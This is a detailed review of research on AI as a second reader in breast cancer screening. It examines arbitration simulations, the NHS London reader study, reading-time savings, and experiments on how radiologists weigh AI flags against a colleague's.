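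Even 63% would be hard to achieve. In the Norwegian study of AI marks, radiologists reviewing the cases in retrospect judged that only about a quarter of the correctly marked interval cancers had been missed or had shown a significant sign. An arbitrator would not know which women later developed cancer. The comparison is rough because the software and populations differ, but it suggests that many of these cancers would be hard to recall even if an AI marked them.

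Recalls depended almost entirely on the third group. If the arbitrator recalled more than 6.5% of the women without cancer (about 1,300 women), the recall rate rose above the programme's 3.38%. That limit lies between ScreenTrustCAD's rates for lone AI flags and lone radiologist flags, so a modest change in arbitrators' habits could decide whether the AI raised or lowered recalls. Marinovich and colleagues could not say how real arbitrators would behave.

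### Borrowing the accuracy of past arbitrators

Researchers can also measure how accurate a programme's arbitrators were on the cases they settled, and assume the same accuracy for the rest. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, took this approach with 249,402 screens from the Region of Southern Denmark. They criticised earlier simulations for leaving out disagreements that had no arbitration decision, which leaves a selected set of cases, or for reusing the second reader's decision, which makes the AI's results look more like those of ordinary double reading.

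The AI was Lunit INSIGHT MMG, set to match the average first reader's specificity. When it replaced the first reader, arbitration rose by 0.99 percentage points and detection was 6.09 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 6.03 with two human readers. The researchers found no clear change in recall rate or sensitivity. When the AI replaced the second reader, arbitration rose by 1.22 percentage points and the recall rate fell by 0.06 points, but detection fell to 5.91 per 1,000 and sensitivity fell by 1.58 points.

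The difference arose because second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate, so replacing them reduced performance more. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which used largely the same screens, gives a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader alone, so the first reader left many cancers for others to find. In both arrangements, the simulated programme found more of the interval cancers and fewer of the cancers that the original readers had detected. The researchers set the operating point on the same examinations they used for testing, which may overstate the AI's performance.

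An Australian team made a similar assumption with 149,105 screening episodes from BreastScreen Victoria, the state's screening programme. Their own AI replaced the first or second reader at random, and a simulated third reader settled every disagreement, even where a real arbitration decision existed. The simulated reader had a 97.5% chance of recalling a woman with cancer and a 56.3% chance of correctly dismissing a woman without it, matching the rates of Victoria's real third readers. Compared with actual practice, the simulation resulted in 33 more detected cancers (3.1%), 354 fewer false recalls (6%) and 11.6% more arbitration.

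The Victorian team objected to using a replaced reader as the arbitrator because a cancer that is hard for one reader tends to be hard for another. Their own method has a related weakness, because the 97.5% rate comes from disagreements between two people, in which a radiologist had usually seen the cancer and could point it out to the third reader. The simulation applies the same rate to faint cancers that only the AI flagged. When real readers arbitrated in Warren and colleagues' study, they overruled the AI on some interval and next-round cancers.

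The assumption errs in the other direction for healthy women. A third reader who correctly dismisses 56.3% of them recalls the other 43.7%, more than nine times ScreenTrustCAD's recall rate for women flagged only by AI. The Victorian simulation therefore probably overestimates both how many cancers flagged only by AI would be detected and how many healthy women flagged only by AI would be recalled. These errors do not cancel out, because one affects the detection rate and the other the recall rate.

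### When the arbitrator leans towards the AI

All the simulations described so far assume that the AI's opinion does not affect the arbitrator's decision. The Victorian team also modelled arbitrators who, when they disagreed with the AI, switched to its decision with a set probability, which the researchers varied from 0% to 50%. In one version the arbitrator could switch whether the AI was right or wrong, which is a simple model of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an automated system). In a second version the arbitrator could switch only when the AI was right, and in a third only when it was wrong.

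When the human reader flags a cancer and the AI does not, an uninfluenced arbitrator recalls the woman 97.5% of the time. If the arbitrator gives way to the AI in 30% of disagreements, that falls to about 68%. When only the AI flags the cancer, the same tendency raises the chance of recall from 97.5% to just about 98.3%, because it was already close to 100%.

In the model, the AI could do a great deal of harm but very little to help find cancer. Arbitrators who switched only when the AI was right made fewer false recalls but found hardly any more cancers. If they switched regardless of whether the AI was right, or only when it was wrong, sensitivity fell below that of actual practice once they reversed roughly 30% of the disputed decisions.

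The Victorian team took this as a sign that the arrangement is robust. But the 30% margin depends on an arbitrator who starts out recalling nearly every cancer. If real arbitrators dismiss many of the cancers that only an AI flags, the programme starts with a smaller gain, and less influence would eliminate it. Such arbitrators would also gain more from trusting the AI when it is right. The model cannot show which kind of influence is more common, because the researchers chose the switching probabilities without observing any readers.

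### How many disagreements the AI creates

Studies differ in how often the reader and the AI disagree nearly as much as in their assumptions about how disagreements are settled. In Sharma and colleagues' three UK centres, the AI's specificity was 89% to 90%, while the first readers' was 95% to 97%. The AI therefore flagged many healthy women whom the reader did not, and arbitration nearly quadrupled. In Denmark and Victoria, the researchers chose operating points at which the AI's specificity was about the same as a human reader's, and arbitration rose much less.

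*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google system on 115,973 women from five English screening services. The researchers, many of whom worked at Google, chose a separate operating point for each service and simulated the AI as second reader. Arbitration reads rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Cancer detection rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at services that arbitrate all recalls, and from 8.5 to 10.2 at those that arbitrate only disagreements.

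This gain is much larger than in the other simulations, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and credited the AI with the interval and next-round cancers it flagged, about a quarter of the total. But the starting figure of 8.7 is also higher than the actual rates of 7.6 and 7.1 at the two services that arbitrated all recalls. The simulation therefore probably counts some cancers that readers flagged but arbitrators dismissed. If so, it may also count cancers that the AI flagged but arbitrators would dismiss, and the gain after real arbitration would be smaller.

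The same team then ran the AI on new mammograms at two London services, without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it flagged 11.3% of examinations at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Even if the AI had flagged every woman the reader flagged, the AI and the reader would have disagreed on at least 7% of examinations at each service. The team had set the AI's operating points using images from around 2016, and by late 2023 the equipment and the readers' habits had changed.

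After about two weeks, the researchers made the AI less sensitive. Its flag rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at both. A programme that planned its arbitration meetings around the simulation could have run short of arbitrators within days. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a reader study from Strasbourg, likewise warns that simulations on past data may underestimate the burden of arbitration.

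The extra disagreements also reduce the time the AI saves. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the AI would cut the total reading workload by 44.8% if an arbitration took as long as an ordinary read, but by 30.0% if it took four times as long.

### Asking a second person before the arbitrator

One way to avoid most of this arbitration is to have a second person read the examination when the AI disagrees with the first reader. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening*, published in 2023, simulated this on 280,594 examinations from seven sites in two countries. The AI counts as the second reader only if it agrees with the first, and an examination goes to arbitration only if the two people disagree.

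The AI agreed with the first reader on 245,395 examinations (87%), and these needed no second human read. The other 35,199 (13%) would all have gone to arbitration if the AI had been an independent reader. With a second person reading them first, only 5,056 (2% of all examinations) went to arbitration. Recall and cancer detection were no worse than with two human readers.

Ordinary readers would take over most of the work that an independent AI creates for arbitrators. Kelly and colleagues note that some English services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so a second read may be easier to staff than an arbitration.

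This design also largely removes the problem of missing decisions, because the archive contains the second reader's opinion on each of the 35,199 examinations and an arbitration decision wherever the two readers disagreed. The rule that Sharma and colleagues used fits this arrangement well because the second reader settles most of the disputes, although it is a poor model of an arbitrator choosing between a reader and an AI.

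The drawback is that the AI's flag alone cannot send a woman to arbitration. If the first reader misses a cancer and the AI flags it, a second reader reviews the images, but the woman goes to arbitration only if that reader flags her too. The simulation reuses the second reader's past decision, so a cancer that reader missed then is missed again.

In practice, the second reader would read about one examination in eight instead of a full set of mostly undisputed mammograms, and would know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed about each one. They might search more carefully and find cancers that the original reader missed, or they might flag more healthy women and send more cases to arbitration. The paper calls for research on this second reader, whose past decisions were made during ordinary double reading.

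## The NHS reader study of arbitration with an AI second reader

Warren and colleagues replaced the simulated arbitrator with real readers. They took past examinations from two London screening centres, worked out which would have gone to arbitration if an AI had been the second reader, and had 22 qualified readers settle those cases in pairs. Under the same conditions, the same readers also settled the cases that went to arbitration when both initial readers were human.

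### Two versions of the same screening round

The researchers selected 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each centre, most of whom had attended screening in 2016. They excluded 4,354 whose images the AI could not process, because the women had implants, needed repeat images or had more or fewer than the standard four images, and another 44 with unclear records. This left 45,602 women. Follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. In that time 723 women were diagnosed with cancer: 352 from the original screen, 136 as interval cancers and 235 at the next round. Local records contained too few interval cancers, so the researchers added cases from 2011 to 2018 to match the national figures.

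Every woman appears in both arms of the study. In the human arm, the two opinions come from the people who originally read her mammogram. In the AI arm, the first reader's opinion stays and the Google system from Kelly and colleagues' simulation replaces the second reader. Google set the operating point for each centre using 10,000 other examinations from that centre.

Centre 1 sends only disagreements to arbitration, while Centre 2 sends every examination that either reader has flagged. These rules produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm, or 8,732 in all. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers, with an average of 13.5 years' experience, made the decisions. They worked outside normal hours in batches of ten cases that mixed the two arms, and paired up according to who was available.

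### What the pairs saw

A pair first looked at the mammogram and, if the woman had attended before, at the images from her previous screen. In the human arm, they then received a sheet with both readers' opinions and their diagrams of the suspicious areas. Research radiographers had copied these sheets by hand from the original paperwork, leaving out the original arbitration decision.

In the AI arm, the sheet contained only the first reader's opinion and came with a copy of the mammogram on which the AI had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The software scores each box and displays those that score above the operating point, but the pairs of readers did not see the scores, so they could not tell how far above it a box had scored. Each pair then agreed on whether to recall the woman and, if so, drew their own box around the area that worried them.

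The researchers could not hide from arbitrators which arm a case belonged to, because the AI's opinion appeared as boxes on the image and a person's as notes on paper. They point out that arbitrators would see the same difference in a real clinic. But without blinding, the study cannot separate a reaction to AI itself from a reaction to the particular examinations it flagged. Separating the two requires experiments that randomly vary what readers are told about who read first.

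### Results after arbitration

| | Centre 1, two humans | Centre 1, human and AI | Centre 2, two humans | Centre 2, human and AI | Both, two humans | Both, human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations arbitrated | 891 (3.9%) | 2,158 (9.4%) | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) | 3,449 (7.6%) | 5,283 (11.6%) |
| Women recalled | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Sensitivity | 48.1% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
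| Specificity | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| PPV | 17.0% | 20.7% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 18.0% | 20.0% |

The sensitivities look low because more than half of the 723 cancers were ones the programme had not found at the time. Across both centres, sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with the AI (95% confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arm non-inferior if they could rule out a loss of more than five points in either sensitivity or specificity, and it passed easily on both.

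The five-point margin was very generous for specificity. It would have allowed about 2,200 more false recalls, when the human arm had only about 1,600. Warren and colleagues accept that they could have used a smaller margin. The choice didn't affect the specificity result, because specificity was slightly higher with the AI.

Arbitrations more than doubled at Centre 1 but recalls fell, probably because fewer women were recalled without arbitration. The published percentages imply that the centre recalled about 750 women this way when both readers were human, but only about 360 when the AI was the second reader. According to Kelly and colleagues, human second readers there could see the first reader's opinion, which makes agreement more likely, while the AI assessed only the images. Several hundred women whom two human readers would have recalled directly therefore went to arbitrating pairs,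 who must have decided not to recall many of them.

The AI added fewer arbitrations at Centre 2 than at Centre 1 because so many examinations there already went to arbitration. The two human readers at Centre 2 had between them flagged 11.2% of the women without cancer before arbitration, compared with 6.4% at Centre 1, presumably because they knew that a panel would check every flag. With the AI as second reader, the consensus recall rate fell from roughly 27% to 23% at Centre 1 and from 37% to 30% at Centre 2 (calculated from the published percentages). The share of all women recalled at Centre 2 still hardly changed.

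### What happened to the cancers the AI flagged early

The first reader and the AI together flagged 473 of the 723 cancers, 70 more than the two human readers did. After arbitration, the lead fell to nine cancers. The table gives the underlying numbers, calculated from the published sensitivities. Cancers "kept" are those that ended in recall, including those Centre 1 recalled without arbitration.

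| Cancers | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: kept | Share kept | Human and AI: flagged | Human and AI: kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected (352) | 352 | 326 | 93% | 349 | 325 | 93% |
| Interval (136) | 21 | 8 | 38% | 44 | 12 | 27% |
| Next-round (235) | 30 | 13 | 43% | 80 | 19 | 24% |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 86% | 473 | 356 | 75% |

Arbitration reduced sensitivity for interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8% in the AI arm and from 15.4% to 5.9% in the human arm. For next-round cancers, sensitivity fell from 34.0% to 8.1% in the AI arm and from 12.8% to 5.5% in the human arm. Across both types, the AI arm still detected ten more cancers after arbitration than the human arm (31 against 21). Warren and colleagues do not consider this difference notable, and conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

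The results fell far short of the figures in the simulations. The London pairs and Centre 1's direct recalls together kept a quarter of the interval and next-round cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged, compared with the 97.5% assumed in the Victorian model. For interval cancers alone, the share was 27%, well below the 63% that Marinovich and colleagues' arbitrator needed. Detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, whereas Kelly and colleagues had projected 10.2.

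### Ninety-three cancers and 2,307 healthy women

In 93 cases, the AI flagged a woman who had cancer or later developed it, but the pair decided against recall. Thirteen were screen-detected cancers, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. The pairs also overruled the AI on 2,307 (73.8%) of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged.

The AI had flagged 105 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%. They were about as likely to overrule the AI when the woman had a cancer that the programme had missed as when she had no cancer. They overruled only 13 of about 332 correct flags on screen-detected cancers, but those are by definition cancers that human readers had been able to see.

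If arbitrators had accepted every AI flag, the programme would have recalled another 2,400 women to find at most 93 cancers, or one for every 26 recalls. Among the women whom the AI arm did recall, one in five had cancer. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. Further tests might also have missed tumours that would otherwise come to light three years later. Any useful change has to help arbitrators identify the 93 cancers, which is much harder than persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

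Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a Google account of the research, write that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the AI on these cancers. The decisions were wrong, but whether the panels could have decided better depends on how much information the images and the AI's boxes gave them.

### Why the pairs overruled correct flags

Some of the AI's boxes were in the wrong place. Radiologists and consultant radiographers who had not taken part in the study marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of the 84, the AI had not marked the cancer. In such a case, a pair that examined the boxed area and found nothing wrong was right about that area, even though the case counts as a cancer that the AI correctly flagged.

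Recalling a woman when the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast might still have led to the diagnosis, because an ultrasound scan or further X-rays could find a tumour elsewhere in that breast. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases but the correct lesion in only 58.1%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. Finding a tumour this way would depend heavily on luck, and an arbitrator cannot be expected to recall a woman for normal-looking tissue on the chance that something is wrong nearby.

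That leaves 48 women in whom the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. Four of these women had another cancer that the AI missed. In 20 of the 48, the AI had also drawn boxes elsewhere. Warren and colleagues suggest that the extra boxes may have distracted the pairs. The cancer cases in which the pairs overruled the AI averaged 1.27 false boxes, nearly three times as many as those in which they agreed with it.

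That average is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes the 36 women whose boxes were all in the wrong place, so it partly counts the AI's location errors a second time. An average of 1.27 is also not unusual for a flagged examination. Women without cancer averaged 0.12 false boxes, but 93% of them had none, and the rest had about 1.7 each. Distraction could at most explain the cases with both a correct box and a false one. In 24 women, the AI marked only the cancer, and the pair still decided against recall.

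Earlier mammograms are a more promising explanation. The AI looks only at the current images, while the pairs could check whether a finding had changed since the last screen. If it looked the same three years earlier, they had a reason to think it harmless. Of the 93 women, 75.3% had earlier images, compared with 50.5% of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. When earlier images were available, the pairs said these changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cancers and 60.0% of all arbitrated cases in that arm.

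The paper's discussion gives different figures. The share of arbitrated cases with earlier images is 48.4% there, possibly because that figure covers both arms. The share of overruled cancers in which earlier images changed the decision is 71%, or about 50 of the 70 women rather than 46. Including both arms cannot explain this second discrepancy.

Either way, the gap between 65.7% and 60.0% is small, so earlier images seem to have influenced these decisions only slightly more often than others. The larger gap, in how many women had earlier images at all, may instead arise because human readers flag a much higher share of women at a first screen (11.8%, against 5.5% overall in Kelly and colleagues' data). Most of these women are healthy and none has earlier images from the programme, so they lower the share with such images among arbitrated cases in general. The cancers on which the pairs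 accepted the AI's flag would be a better comparison group.

Warren and colleagues also consider whether the pairs overruled the AI because they could not see why it had flagged a case for recall. A colleague's sheet could include a written opinion as well as a diagram, whereas the AI provided only a box. The researchers propose showing the type of finding and a confidence value for each box, and training readers with feedback on which AI flags turned out to be cancer. These proposals are reasonable, but the study had no arm in which pairs saw an explanation or a score, so it provides no evidence that either would have changed the decisions.

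The evidence on trust is also indirect. Of the 21 readers who completed a survey after the study, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five answers. One did not trust it at all, four trusted it moderately and one trusted it very much. When asked where it was unreliable, 12 said it flagged too many calcifications and 12 mentioned cases with earlier images. The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cancers where they overruled it, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in that arm. But they gave these ratings along with their decisions, and a pair that has just overruled the AI will naturally rate its assessment as poor.

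Arbitrations increased because the AI disagreed with opinions that first readers had recorded years earlier without seeing its output. The number of arbitrations is therefore not evidence of distrust, although Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (2026) presents it that way.

In the published counts for the AI arm, the pairs dismissed 13 of the 19 interval and next-round cancers that only the first reader had flagged. That is 68%, not far below the 76% for the AI's flags, which suggests that distrust of software may not have been the main problem. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and the first reader had also supported some of the AI's flags.

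The same calculation gives a more worrying result for screen-detected cancers. The first reader had flagged 17 that the AI had not, and the pairs dismissed 11 of these, although the programme had originally recalled all 17 women. The pairs may have given the first reader's opinion less weight because the AI had not drawn a box, which is the harm that the Victorian team modelled when their arbitrator gave way to the AI. Another possible explanation is that cancers the AI misses are hard for anyone to see. When they had two human opinions, the pairs still dismissed 26 screen-detected cancers, but the published figures do not show how many of the 11 were among them.

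### How much there was to see

Another possibility is that many of these cancers did not yet look like cancer, even when correctly marked. Two Norwegian radiologists examined this in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed the cases of 61 women with screen-detected cancer whose two previous mammograms had both received AI scores in the top 10%. The two AI systems were Lunit INSIGHT MMG and a Norwegian research model.

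Two years before diagnosis, Lunit's marks matched the site of the later cancer in 35 of 43 women, and the research model's marks did so in 35 of 47. Although the radiologists knew where the tumour had eventually appeared, they judged that 31 of Lunit's 35 correctly marked examinations, and 29 of the research model's 35, showed either nothing at the site or a non-specific sign that would probably not have led to recall. The most common appearance at diagnosis was a mass with spiky edges, which none of the 61 women had shown two or four years earlier.

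These women are a selected group, since both of their earlier examinations had to score highly. The software was also not Google's. But the London pairs faced a harder task than the Norwegian radiologists, because they did not know the outcome and fewer than 600 of the 8,732 arbitrations concerned a woman with cancer. A careful arbitrator would not recall a woman for a faint density that an expert can barely make out in hindsight and that looks like hundreds of others.

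Some early cancers are visible, though. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers after screening with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. They judged that eight had been missed outright, ten had shown a subtle but significant sign, and 28 had shown nothing or only a non-specific sign. If the 80 interval and next-round cancers on which the London pairs overruled the AI were similar, a better-informed arbitrator could have caught a minority of them. The London annotators graded how conspicuous each cancer was, so breaking down the 93 by that grade would help show how large the minority is.

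Wrong location is therefore the best-supported explanation for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer site was known. For the others, the most likely explanation is that the cancer was faint and the earlier images looked much the same. Better explanations from the software might help with some of these cases, but they cannot reveal a tumour that has not yet changed the image.

### What the extra arbitration costs in reading time

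Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of initial reads for examinations that the AI can process. Two people must still read the rest, so the overall reduction is 46%. But the AI added 1,267 arbitrations at Centre 1, or one for every 18 initial reads it saved, and 567 at Centre 2, or one for every 40.

To combine the two, Warren and colleagues counted each arbitration as five ordinary reads. The factor comes from an earlier British study which, as Kelly and colleagues report, timed an arbitration at 132 seconds on average and a single read at 25. For Centre 1 the calculation is:

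time saved = 23,019 reads − (5 × 1,267 extra arbitrations) = 16,684 reads

Warren and colleagues report the saving as a 36% reduction in reading time, which is the saving divided by the 46,038 initial reads in the human arm. But the human arm also spent time on arbitration, equivalent to another 4,455 reads. Including that time lowers the reduction to 33%. The same correction makes a bigger difference at Centre 2, which arbitrated far more to begin with.

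| How the saving is calculated | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of initial reading time (published) | 36% | 44% |
| As a share of all reading time, including arbitration | 33% | 34% |
| The same, if an arbitration takes as long as ten reads | 19% | 24% |

Adding the excluded women, who need two human readers in either arm, lowers the saving across both centres to about 31%. This is close to the 32.1% that Kelly and colleagues estimated for five services, since they included arbitration in the total. A manager planning staffing should probably expect a reduction of about a third, not the 36% to 44% in the published account.

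Even the figure of a third depends on the factor of five, which comes from arbitration between human readers. Arbitration with an AI reader might be faster because nobody has to explain or defend the AI's box at a meeting, or slower if the pair has to search for what triggered it. Where radiographers read but do not arbitrate, a centre would save some of their time but need more from its radiologists, who are the group in short supply.

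### How far the results apply to live screening

The pairs knew that their decisions would not affect any woman's care, and they seem to have been less willing to recall women than real arbitrators. Kelly and colleagues report actual recall rates of 4.9% at Centre 1 and 4.4% at Centre 2 for almost the same women, compared with 4.3% and 4.1% in the study's human arm. In that arm, the pairs dismissed 26 cancers that the screening programme had found in practice. The pairs' reluctance to recall applied to both arms, so it does not make the comparison unfair. However, arbitrators in a live service might recall more of the women whose cancers the AI detected early than the pairs did, and more healthy women too.

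Some of the strictness may come from incomplete paperwork. For 954 women, the copied sheets gave a human reader's opinion but not the location of the finding, so the pair had to work out what the reader had seen. Leaving these women out did not change the non-inferiority result.

The NHS is running a live trial, known as EDITH. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years at 30 sites, starting in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist and co-author of the London study, expects that study's results to help determine how the trial handles examinations that the AI flags and a person considers normal, O'Hare reported for Imperial College London.

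The London results also concern one AI system, used mainly with one make of X-ray machine. Hologic machines took all but nine of the examinations at Centre 1 and 88% of those at Centre 2. On images from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers. This estimate is based on only 35 cancers, but a real difference would not be surprising, because Siemens images made up 0.9% of the AI's training data. Siemens machines make up about 16% of those in the English programme.

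Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers trained with a ten-minute video, 100 example cases with answers, and a pilot round of 28 cases to learn the viewing software. Readers who used the system daily might learn which of its flags to take seriously, but they might also start to follow it when it is wrong. The study was too short to show either effect, and the pairs did not learn the outcomes of the cases they had settled.

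Google built the AI, provided the readers' training and employed several of the paper's authors, but the National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study with public money. The central finding, that arbitration removed most of the AI's early detections, is unfavourable to the developer, which makes it easier to believe. The reading-time estimates deserve more caution because the published percentages use the calculation method that gives the larger saving.

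## Experiments on how readers treat an AI's opinion and a colleague's

The London pairs knew which opinions came from software, so it is unclear how much the source influenced them when they overruled the AI on 93 cancers. Researchers can test this by giving readers marks that all look alike and randomizing both whether a person or an AI made them and whether the readers are told.

### Hiding who read first

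Eloïse Sossavi and colleagues ran such an experiment in Strasbourg and reported it in January 2026 in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer (95 cancers in total). Five radiologists and an AI called Breast-SlimView acted as first readers and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists were the second readers. For each examination, a second reader received boxes from either a radiologist or the AI, chosen at random. A separate random draw decided whether the reader was told the source. The second reader could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add new ones, and that decision was final.

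The researchers set the AI's operating point to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers, and the AI reached 83.6% against their 84.3%. Its specificity was much lower, at 71.5% against 84.5%. Counting each breast separately, the four second readers made 1,760 decisions, half of them after an AI first read. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

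| First reader | Decisions on breasts with cancer | Cancer found | Cancer missed | Decisions on breasts without cancer | Correctly cleared | Wrongly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 172 | 156 (90.7%) | 16 | 708 | 592 (83.6%) | 116 |
| AI | 196 | 167 (85.2%) | 29 | 684 | 544 (79.5%) | 140 |

The final decision was correct 85.0% of the time when a radiologist had read first and 80.8% when the AI had. (The paper's abstract presents the percentages in the AI row as the AI's own accuracy, but they include the second reader's corrections.)

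### Worse decisions, but more corrections

In the first of two analyses of these results, Sossavi and colleagues estimated the total effect of replacing a human first reader with the AI. The odds of a correct decision (the chance of a correct decision divided by the chance of a wrong one) were about 5.7 with a radiologist first and 4.2 with the AI first, an odds ratio of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). This ratio reflects both the AI's accuracy and how second readers responded to the AI.

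The second analysis is meant to isolate the second readers' response. It compares decisions that followed equally correct or incorrect first opinions, and the researchers call the result a controlled direct effect. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14 in the results table, 2.05 in the abstract). Second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's, mostly by dismissing false alarms. But the AI made so many more errors that the final decisions were still worse.

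The analysis does not account for how easy each error was to spot, so it does not establish that radiologists are stricter with software than with each other. About 11% of the AI's false boxes surrounded large calcifications, which are usually harmless, and another 8% contained only normal tissue. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large calcifications, but only 21% of those over masses. If the human first readers rarely flagged large harmless calcifications, their errors would have been harder to correct no matter who had made them.

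The experiment could have tested this, but its main analyses do not compare second readers' corrections when they knew the source with their corrections when they did not. If they corrected more of the AI's errors only when they knew the source, the likely reason would be their attitude to AI, but if they also did so without knowing, the likely reason would be the errors themselves.

The correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when second readers were told who the first reader was. Both figures appear to be shares of all readings rather than of errors, because by the paper's counts second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors, or 48%. The abstract attributes the rise to learning that the first reader was an AI, while the results section compares disclosure with concealment for first readers in general. Disclosure therefore probably helped, but the benefit may not be specific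 to AI.

### Thirteen correct flags dismissed

Second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI but none from radiologists, although the human first readers had made a similar number of correct flags. These 13 dismissals explain the whole difference in sensitivity. If the second readers had accepted them, they would have found 180 of the 196 cancers (91.8%) after an AI first read, slightly more than after a human first read.

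The readers who dismissed the flag knew that it came from an AI in seven of the 13 cases and did not know in the other six. This counts against distrust of the AI as the explanation, because distrust should have put most of the dismissals in the first group. The cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In at least one case, the AI had also drawn a false box in the other breast.

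Thirteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the label. Several of them may involve the same cancer, because all four second readers saw the same women. Readers may also have sometimes guessed the source from the kind of finding in the box.

Each participant in the experiment acted as a second reader, seeing one earlier opinion and deciding alone, even on examinations that nobody had flagged. By contrast, an arbitrator chooses between two conflicting opinions, and panel members have to persuade each other. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes Breast-SlimView.

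### A Swedish study with consensus

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) included a consensus step. The study used 758 screening examinations from Karolinska University Hospital, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists shared the first reads, and a third did the second reads. Two of the three then discussed every examination that either reader had flagged, so at least one of the examination's original readers always took part.

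The radiologists first did all of this without AI. Six weeks later they repeated it with Lunit INSIGHT MMG's scores and marks visible during both reading and discussion. The table also includes the decisions other radiologists had made about the same examinations in actual screening.

| | Women with cancer flagged | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women flagged | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
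| Original screening | 241 of 379 | 232 (61%) | 17 of 379 | 6 (2%) |
| Study without AI | 318 of 379 | 307 (81%) | 126 of 379 | 124 (33%) |
| Study with AI | 295 of 379 | 284 (75%) | 57 of 379 | 53 (14%) |

With AI support, sensitivity after consensus fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Almost all of this change happened before the consensus discussions. In the discussions, the radiologists recalled 97% of women without AI and 96% with it, and dismissed 11 women with cancer in both cases. AI changed which women they flagged for discussion, but they decided the flagged cases in much the same way. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether an AI score changes a consensus decision, especially as real meetings recall a far smaller share of the women they discuss.

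The AI strongly affected the individual reads. On its own, it flagged 69% of the women with cancer and 4% of the healthy women, so it flagged far less often than the study radiologists. Between the two sessions, the readers withdrew 168 flags and added only six. Of the withdrawn flags, 57 concerned women with cancer, and 161 were for findings that the reader had given a middling score of 3 out of 5, so the AI mainly changed the minds of readers who were already unsure.

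The session without AI always came first, so some of the shift might have occurred because the radiologists had become more reluctant to flag by the second session, regardless of the AI. Chance variation between the two readings would have produced changes in both directions, but almost all the changes went one way.

### A senior reader between a junior and an AI

A small Japanese study used a setup closer to arbitration. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* (Nakai, Miyagi and colleagues, 2024) tested five pairs of readers, each with a senior and a junior member, on 278 cases, 90 of them cancers. In the ordinary arrangement, the senior reader reviewed every case and could see the junior's opinion. In the other, the AI was the second reader, and the senior decided only the cases on which the junior and the AI disagreed.

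The junior reader and the AI disagreed in 29% of cases. The senior reader sided with the junior in 63% of these and with the AI in 37%, according to *AI Dual Read Breast Cancer Screening*, a trade publication's summary of the study. Sensitivity was 7.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary double reading, and specificity was 3.4 points lower.

The split could reflect loyalty to a colleague, or the juniors could have been right more often. Siding with the junior led to more missed cancers, while siding with the AI led to slightly more false alarms. The seniors had also read all the cases on their own three months earlier, so they might have backed whoever agreed with their first impression. Showing a preference for people over software would require comparing the 63% with how often seniors side with each party when both are human.

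Some of the gain in sensitivity may have come from cancers that both the junior and the AI flagged, because those flags stood without arbitration. In ordinary double reading, the senior could have overruled the junior on the same cases.

### Following an AI that is wrong

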